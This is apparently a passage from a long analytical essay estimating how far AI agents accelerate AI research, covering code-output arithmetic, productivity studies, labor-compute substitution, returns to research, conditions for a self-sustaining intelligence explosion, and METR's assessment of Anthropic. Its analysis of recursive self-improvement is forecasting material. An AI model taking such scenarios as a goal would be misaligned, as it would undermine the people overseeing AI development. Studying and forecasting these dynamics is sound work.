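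Reliability also matters more as more of the job is automated. If AI got each part right 99% of the time instead of 90%, she would produce 10% more with one part automated, but well over twice as much with nine. In such a job, a small gain from early automation is poor evidence that later gains will be small too.

It is debatable how closely AI research fits this pattern. A large training run does, since a mistake in the data or the code can waste the whole run. But when a small exploratory experiment fails, researchers can see that it failed and try another. If people can check each part of a job separately, as in the example of a 40-hour task split into five, errors no longer multiply through the whole job.

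### Eight times as much code

The best-known example of inferring researcher uplift from output uses Anthropic's code records. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was steady from 2021 to 2024. According to Anthropic, it was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026, though the company cautions that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

In July 2026, Kwa asked what the figure implies for researcher uplift. He assumed that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, which was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumed that AI speeds up only coding and that a line of code is worth as much as before. With a Cobb-Douglas function, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

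The eightfold figure is the amount of code produced rather than the speed of coding, and the two differ if people now spend more or less time on code. Writing M for the growth in code:

M = g × (share of time spent coding now ÷ share before AI)

Combining this with the general formula gives M = g^σ / U^(σ−1). For any elasticity, we can then solve for the speed-up in coding and the uplift. The middle columns of the table show Kwa's results for M = 8, and the last column applies the same method to M = 45.

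| Elasticity | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

With eight times as much code, the uplift is close to 2.8 for every elasticity in the table. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers must have moved much of their time from coding to that work, which then goes faster. To produce so much code in the little time left, they must be coding 23 times as fast. If code is a good substitute, they now code for most of the week, and a speed-up of about 5 is enough to explain the output.

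That these effects nearly cancel is partly a coincidence. For elasticities near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately:

b(1 − b) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that the figure has since risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level for the third quarter of 2026. At 45, the uplift in the table ranges from 3.7 to 12.2, so anyone who repeats Kwa's calculation with the new figure also needs to know the elasticity.

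Even with M fixed at 8, the uplift depends heavily on the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa kept this share at 50% for simplicity and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. With a Cobb-Douglas function, a share of 30% gives an uplift of 1.9, 40% gives 2.3 and 60% gives 3.5. That range is far wider than the one from varying the elasticity.

### What the extra code is worth

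Kwa's main estimate treats all code alike, but AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code that could ruin a large experiment. He also tried a version in which the speed-up on high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If half of coding time before AI went to low-stakes code, eight times as much code implies a speed-up of about 23 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and researcher uplift falls to 2.49.

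The uplift estimate is lower if low-stakes code took up more of coding time. If its share was 90%, a ninefold speed-up on low-stakes code is enough to explain the extra code, and uplift is 2.33. If its share was only 30%, the speed-up must have been 45-fold, which by assumption also means a larger speed-up on high-stakes code, and uplift is 2.66. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible.

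A more serious objection is that AI may use more lines for the same purpose. METR's early-2025 trial provides some evidence from ten developers who finished issues both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI, and Kwa's central figure is 1.83. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, which lowers uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08 in the version with low-stakes code.

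The trial used much older models, so the true correction could be larger or smaller. Kwa doubts that it is much more than 2, because most of the increase in code came after the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. Code per person was then 2.5 times the old level, and it rose to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters. Kwa has seen little sign that the newer models are much wordier, but he concedes that researchers who no longer have time to read their code might let it become bloated.

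Some of the code may also do something new that contributes little to research. At METR, people have given agents such Cadillac tasks as diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa notes that these tasks must have some value if people spend their time sensibly. Most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such code, so it must be worth at least 4% as much as the ordinary code they could have written by hand in the time the Cadillac task would have taken without AI.

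How much this matters depends on how common such code is. Suppose half of Anthropic's code is worth a tenth as much as the rest. Eight times as much code is then equivalent to 4.4 times as much ordinary code, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.1. If all the code is also 1.83 times as wordy, uplift is about 1.5. But some work that people would never have done by hand is valuable. Anthropic reports that in April Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

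The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research. They may instead write more code because it has become fun or because their company encourages it. Kwa doesn't estimate the size of this effect but expects it to grow as AI makes coding easier. The effect could undermine the whole inference. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, as under Amdahl's law, a sensible researcher who used to code half of the time would never produce more than twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence that the elasticity is higher than Amdahl's law implies, but a sceptic could equally conclude that much of the code adds nothing.

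Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, gives these objections more weight. In a comment that Kwa prints, Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, which gives a Cobb-Douglas uplift of 1.6. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 for a single researcher is plausible, but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much based on one metric. He also worries more about who counts as a contributor, since the average would shift if, for example, people who seldom write code dropped out of the count.

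Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents is probably over 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. If AI also sped up the rest of the job by a factor of 1.3, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing around 4 times as much as they would without AI, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. None of these figures is an estimate of the whole company's pace, which also depends on computing power.

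Rush's objections seem strong enough that the code count alone can't establish an uplift above 2. Anthropic could settle part of the dispute with data it probably has. Kwa suggests measuring how researchers now divide their time, which would narrow the estimate of the elasticity. Anthropic could also have experts compare samples of old and new code for length and usefulness.

### Evidence from whole jobs

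Studies of whole jobs measure what people produce, earn or release, so they don't need a formula to add up tasks. The effects they measure are mostly much smaller than those for single tasks.

The best-known study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who didn't yet. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports that workers with the assistant resolved 14 to 15% more issues per hour. The gain was 34% for novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), while highly skilled workers gained very little and sometimes did slightly worse work.

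Customer support is an unusually favorable case for measuring a whole job because resolving issues is most of the work and the company already counts how many are resolved. The assistant could also pass on what experienced workers had learned from past conversations, which would explain why novices gained the most. Support workers have little opportunity to shift towards other tasks, so the result is weak evidence about people who choose their own work.

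In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard studied a much wider range of jobs in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. They found no significant effect on recorded pay or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

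The Danish data are from before coding agents became common, so they don't measure the effects of current AI. Pay and hours are also poor measures of output. An employee on a fixed salary who starts producing 10% more may earn the same and work the same hours for years. The 3% figure is better evidence about productivity, but it relies on people's own estimates.

A randomized trial in Kenya measured business results instead. It gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4 assistant for five months and the others a standard business guide. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reports no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8 to 10% worse. Advice is only one part of running a business, and owners who can't tell good advice from bad may hurt their business by following it.

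In software, gains shrink as the measure gets closer to what users receive. DeLong, in *Programmer "Productivity"*, quotes the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch as reporting that programmers using AI created or edited almost 300% more files and submitted 150% more work for review, but made only 30% more full releases, and downloads didn't rise. The uplift is therefore nearly 4x when measured by files but 1.3x when measured by releases. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes a similar pattern in research by Demirer and colleagues, who found more new applications without a corresponding rise in total use.

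### How large task gains and small job effects fit together

The measured gains on tasks can be right even if the gain on the whole job is much smaller. Suppose a Danish office worker spends 10% of a 40-hour week writing reports, and a chatbot makes half of that work five times as fast. Two hours of writing now take 24 minutes, which saves her 1.6 hours. If she spends half an hour checking what the chatbot wrote, she saves 1.1 hours, or a little under 3% of her week. Researchers would be right to report both a fivefold speed-up in writing, from a trial on the reports that suit AI, and a saving of about an hour a week, from a survey.

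That hour will appear in records of output only if she uses it for something her employer counts. She might instead take a longer break, improve a report that was already good enough, or finish her part of a project earlier and then wait for a colleague. Her employer might still gain without paying her more.

Organizations may also have to change before they benefit much. Training people and rearranging work takes effort that doesn't count as output, so measured productivity can fall at first even if the investment pays off later. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* cites this as one possible reason the effects in firms are still small. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, about 70% of firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years. A separate study of more than 12,000 European firms estimated that adopting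 AI raised productivity by 4%.

The same formulas can produce both the Danish result and Kwa's. Under Amdahl's law, AI would produce the Danish uplift of 1.03 if it made 5% of a job 2.5 times as fast. Kwa's researchers spent half of their time on work that AI now does several times as fast, and they could choose to do much more of it. The Danish figure therefore doesn't imply that uplift at an AI company must be small, and Kwa's estimate can't be applied to an office where AI is suited to only a few hours of work a week.

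## From faster researchers to a faster research program

Kwa's simplest formula gives an uplift of 2.8 for each researcher at Anthropic, but the company's research would speed up by less than that. Suppose a project consists of ten experiments, each building on the result of the one before. A researcher spends three days preparing and analyzing each experiment, and the machines take four days to run it, so the project takes 70 days. If AI makes her three times as fast, each experiment takes five days instead of seven. The project then takes 50 days, so it moves only 1.4 times as fast.

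She could start a second project while she waits, but it would need its own machines. If she tried her most promising ideas first, she will probably learn less from each new experiment than from the last.

### A rule for labor and computing power

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has proposed a rule for combining labor with computing power. Kwa uses it to turn researcher uplift into research acceleration:

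acceleration = (labor uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If computing power stays the same, a labor uplift of 2.83 multiplies the pace by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. To double the pace, labor uplift would have to reach 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines labor uplift as how many times faster all of a company's staff would have to work, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it. Four times as many staff would help much less than staff who work four times as fast, since extra people can't shorten a chain of experiments that depend on each other. An agent that lets someone run four projects side by side may therefore provide a labor uplift of less than 4.

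The rule covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for building models. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. An uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 1.77 times as fast, so overall progress is 1.51 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3). The exponents are also rough guesses, and Greenblatt finds labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

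| Exponent on labor | Algorithmic progress at an uplift of 2.83 | Overall AI progress at an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift that doubles algorithmic progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.51 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 1.71 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Anthropic's view is far more conservative. The company wrote that doubling its overall pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a 40-fold uplift if the fourfold figure from its staff survey measures labor uplift. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would require an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts that the survey measured labor uplift, and guessed that the true labor uplift from the same model was about 1.55-fold, which would make algorithmic progress only 1.27 times as fast.

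Spending offers a rough check on the exponents. If a company divides its budget well and the Cobb-Douglas function is right, each input's exponent equals its share of the budget. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses labor's share of all US research spending, about 70%, which gives an exponent of 0.7. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research budgets on computing power. That leaves a third for labor, so an uplift of 2.83 gives an acceleration of 1.41. The lower exponent seems more relevant for AI research, because most other research fields use far less computing power.

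### Whether computing power sets a ceiling

Under Greenblatt's rule, enough labor can produce any pace, even without more machines. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is below 1, there is instead a maximum pace that no amount of labor can exceed. With L for labor uplift, σ for the elasticity and equal weight on both inputs, the pace is:

[½ + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

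| Elasticity | Pace at a labor uplift of 2.83 | At 100 | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.59 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.64 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 10 | No limit |

The elasticity matters mainly when the uplift is large, as in the formula for a single researcher. The uplift would be large in a future laboratory with vast numbers of automated researchers.

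Economists have estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's argument that a similar value in AI research would stop any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers such estimates a poor guide because they come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automation could multiply research labor by thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies reorganize to use whatever has become plentiful. Forethought thinks an elasticity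 between 0.83 and 1 is most likely, but it bases this partly on its sense that a ceiling below ten times the current pace is implausible, which is close to what the two sides disagree about.

Greenblatt and Lifland support that sense with a thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine a laboratory with the usual computing power but far fewer researchers and much less time. If you expect it to make much less progress than today's laboratories, you should also expect a laboratory with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

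The comparison offers some evidence, but the two effects may differ in size. Under the formula, with an elasticity of 0.71, a laboratory with a tenth of the labor is about four times slower, while one with ten times the labor is only 2.4 times faster.

### How large an experiment has to be

Researchers can get more out of the same machines. Forethought suggests running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping unpromising ones early and making the code more efficient. Algorithmic progress also helps. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level.

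Skeptics reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. As the largest runs grow, useful experiments have to grow too, and better algorithms don't increase the number a laboratory can run.

Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past decade, so the number of experiments at that scale has fallen. If these experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it has not. This counts against an absolute bottleneck, but the number of researchers grew greatly over that decade, which could have hidden a partial one.

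History also supports the skeptics. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a literature review and small-scale tests by a University of Chicago team. The team found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a related estimate that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If much of the benefit appears only in large models, a laboratory that stopped buying machines would gain less from new algorithms even if its researchers kept finding them.

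Some forecasting models assume the skeptics are right. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress results from investment in computing power, which rules out a software-only explosion.

### Opposite answers from the same records

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, and compared the fall in price with the rise in computing power per employee.

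They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 from 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. That would mean labor can easily replace computing power. When they replaced the amount of computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

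A hypothetical company shows how both results can come from the same history. Its computing power becomes four times cheaper relative to pay, its staff doubles, and its research computing grows 64-fold, or 32-fold per person. The elasticity is therefore ln 32 / ln 4, or 2.5.

But the company's largest training run has also grown 64-fold. A near-frontier experiment now costs 16 times as much relative to pay, and the company can run as many in total as before, which is half as many per person. The elasticity is therefore ln 2 / ln 16, or 0.25. Which calculation is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest runs, which is the original dispute.

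The data can't settle the question either. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third of the computing power used for training, for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated, and a different method lowers it to 0.89, below the threshold of 1.

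Experiments would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper option: asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### When ideas get harder to find

Greenblatt's rule describes the pace at one moment and does not account for diminishing returns. Economists describe these with the return to research, r. If doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency, so that training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, r is 1. If it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

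Ho and Whitfill estimated r from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. With computing weighted at two thirds, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Algorithmic efficiency across the field roughly tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3.2, or a little under 1. When they measured effort by counting published papers, their central estimates were above 1, with very wide ranges on both sides. Both methods miss some outside research that AI companies build on. If that research has grown more slowly than the companies have, the true r is higher.

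If r is 1, a laboratory has to triple its effort every year just to keep tripling efficiency, so a one-time uplift speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose AI raises research effort by a factor of 1.77 and then stops improving, while staff and computing power keep growing as before. Progress speeds up at first, but the laboratory uses up ideas sooner, and progress gradually slows to its old rate. The laboratory ends up with algorithms 1.77 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which puts it about six months ahead.

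Uplift has to keep rising to produce a lasting increase in pace. If labor uplift grows by 50% every year, effort grows by an extra factor of 1.5^0.55, or 1.25, each year. Efficiency then improves 3.75-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about 20% faster on a logarithmic scale.

Kwa calculates that research would go 5.1 times as fast if computing power grew eightfold in two years while labor uplift reached 3.5. That figure is better read as growth in research effort rather than speed, because much of the extra effort would go into finding harder ideas. Computing power has grown at about that rate for years without such an acceleration.

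Full automation could still produce a large speed-up without an explosion. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the speed-up in this case, assuming computing power keeps growing at a constant rate. Part of the speed-up comes from research labor growing faster, since AI researchers can improve and multiply more quickly than a company can hire people.

### When the speed-up feeds itself

Better algorithms make better AI, which can then do more research. Whitfill and Wu work out when this loop produces explosive progress, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and computing power stays fixed. Their conditions, rewritten in terms of r, depend on the disputed elasticity.

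| Elasticity between labor and computing power | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by the exponent on labor is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Progress would explode even with a fixed human staff |

With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, r would have to be above 1.8. With an exponent of one third, it would have to be above 3, and Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates fall short of that. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the last row implausible.

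Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the feedback could outrun diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, agrees that diminishing returns alone probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but finds mixed evidence on computing power. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress but no runaway takeoff.

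Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies when AI does only part of the research. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. In words, a gain in algorithms must improve the models enough, and the better models must add enough research effort, to more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. In symbols:

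r × m × k > 1

- r is the return to research.
- m is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- k is the number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

They set r to 1 and k to 6.5, so the threshold for m is 1/6.5, or about 15%. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. If m is at the threshold, those seven points triple research effort. Because r is 1, that is just enough to keep the pace steady. The pace rises if m is higher, but if m is lower, it falls unless the laboratory adds people or machines.

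To estimate the current value of m, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If uplift rose from nothing to Anthropic's reported factor of 4 over those 16 points, each point added about 9% (4^(1/16) − 1). That is below the threshold even with a factor of 4, which they think is probably too high.

Using the 9% also assumes that research effort grows as fast as labor uplift. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, research effort grows only about 5% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide faster recent growth. If uplift had gone from 2 to 4 over the last four points, labor uplift would have grown 19% per point over that stretch and research effort 10%.

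A laboratory can speed up without crossing the threshold into self-sustaining acceleration. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic recently made two years' worth of progress in one. That progress could reflect either self-sustaining acceleration or a temporary boost.

### The least certain quantities

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for m, because studies of uplift usually compare people with and without AI and rarely measure what one more point of capability adds to a whole research program. In a METR note on the paper (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

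One can also estimate m from spending. Older data suggest that one more point on the index is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers gives m. Even at 30%, that share would have to be at least half for m to reach 15%. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not report the share itself.

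The return to research, r, is also uncertain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress across all stages of training range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort triples each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold for m falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If research effort is growing faster than that, perhaps because companies now run so many agents, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

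k is the best measured of the three. But its estimate depends on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability just as larger training runs do, at every scale, and the evidence on pretraining casts doubt on this.

Any of these quantities can change, so an acceleration could start and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process can't make training more than twice as efficient. Some algorithms also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

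Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more machines and data, and this could keep an acceleration going for longer. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one in which models help improve algorithms, and shortages of power or capital could limit it.

### Choosing what to try

When computing power is scarce, research judgment matters more, because it determines how much a laboratory learns from each experiment. Suppose computing power limits a laboratory to 100 experiments a month, and one idea in twenty works, so it gets five successes. Writing code faster doesn't change that number, but choosing ideas well enough that one in ten works doubles it to ten. Agents that propose thousands of plausible but mediocre ideas could lower the number of successes.

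Forethought reports a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times faster. The guesses cover every kind of skill, not only judgment, and eight of them are weak evidence. But if the figure is roughly right, better researchers could speed up progress a lot without extra computing power.

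So far AI seems to have helped more with execution than with judgment. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its speedup from AI was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment, and models have done poorly on some of METR's judgment tasks. But they are improving. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025. A win rate on individual decisions doesn't show whether a model could choose a whole research direction.

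If people have to keep making such choices, even a small amount of human work could limit the whole program. Suppose judgment takes 10% of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly. By Amdahl's law, labor uplift can't exceed 10x, and by Greenblatt's rule, algorithmic progress then can't exceed about 3.5 times its old pace.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a model where better technology both increases research per chip and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. How quickly AI will automate judgment is especially hard to predict. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing new model architectures, where verifying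 results takes a lot of resources.

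## Checking the estimate against records from AI laboratories

The steps so far lead to a prediction for Anthropic. Under Kwa's simplest formula, the eightfold rise in code per engineer means each researcher gets 2.8 times as much done. Under Greenblatt's rule for combining labor with computing power, overall AI progress is then 1.5 times as fast as before. If we start instead from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported in March, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

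Records from inside the laboratories can test the prediction for Anthropic, which is about output, but most of them measure inputs or activity. Inputs are what a laboratory puts into research, such as money, computing power and agents' running time. Activity is what people and agents do with those inputs, such as writing code and running experiments. Output is what the laboratory gets from that work, mainly better models.

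### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks ending on October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. They also reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training runs, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling this access unprecedented, but METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

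METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and says it would not be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on such tasks matches progress in real-world ability. AP (2026) summarized the finding more broadly, saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. If models are improving more slowly at work that can't be checked automatically, progress in their research judgment may have sped up much less.

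Readers also can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have resolved the question.

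Bot Mutiny lists other facts that bear on METR's independence. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question. These facts don't show that the estimate is wrong, but outsiders can't reproduce it and have to treat it as the judgment of well-informed people.

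### From 1.9 to 1.4

The main figure that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical uncertainty.

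The figure depends on whose models are included. It is 1.9 with Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 with models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case scores from different companies don't belong on the same trend line and 1.9 is the better figure.

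The ratio of recent to earlier progress depends heavily on the earlier rate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the index rose by 8 points a year before October 2025 and by 15.2 points in the year since, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 10.9 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4.

A single jump can also look like a faster pace. If the index normally rose by 8 points a year but one unusually large model added another 7, it would rise by 15 points that year and by 8 the next. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether a one-off jump in training compute could instead explain recent progress. Mowshowitz concedes that a jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the results for the public models alone, but says that the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7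 to 1.9.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It had seen Anthropic's data on this, so its view should count for more than outside guesses. But it warns that the earlier rate might have been unusually slow, and that models now get close to full marks on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves fewer tests that can distinguish the newest models.

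### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress can speed up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. Epoch AI found that several public measures of capability began rising faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024, which suggests that a new training method can have a large effect by itself. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain.

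If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, then AI alone makes progress 1.72 times as fast. That is between the 1.5 predicted from Anthropic's code and the 1.8 predicted from its staff poll. The table shows the labor uplift that would explain each of METR's figures, calculated by applying Greenblatt's rule in reverse and again assuming that 80% of the increase is due to AI.

| Growth in scores relative to the earlier rate | Pace due to AI alone | Implied labor uplift |
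|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 8.7 |

The central figure implies a labor uplift of 3.8, close to the fourfold gain in the March poll. But in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gets a much higher number from the same assessment. She assumes AI is roughly doubling overall progress. Since AI speeds up only the search for better algorithms, she calculates that this search must be going 2 to 3 times as fast. She gives labor and computing power equal weight, so labor uplift must be the square of that, or about 4 to 9. She then raises the estimate to about 10 because several months of faster progress have used up easier ideas and staying at the new pace takes more and more labor.

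Cotra notes that her figure fits informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models give them a roughly 12-fold uplift. So one set of assumptions matches the staff's March answer, and another matches their more recent answer, which is three times as high. Uplift may have risen that much as the models improved. But agreement with surveys is weak support for either calculation, because modest changes in the assumptions move the result from 4 to 10.

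Predictions made in advance are a better test. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. If METR's central estimate is right, careful forecasters using this kind of reasoning were too conservative. They had good formulas but probably put too low a labor uplift into them. Greenblatt's estimate for an earlier model, for example, was only about 1.55.

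The acceleration also came without full automation, so a laboratory can apparently speed up its research a lot with agents that still depend on people. METR reports that AI working without people can't yet produce major advances in the core parts of training a model, although some researchers saw "signs of life". In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

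### Just below two

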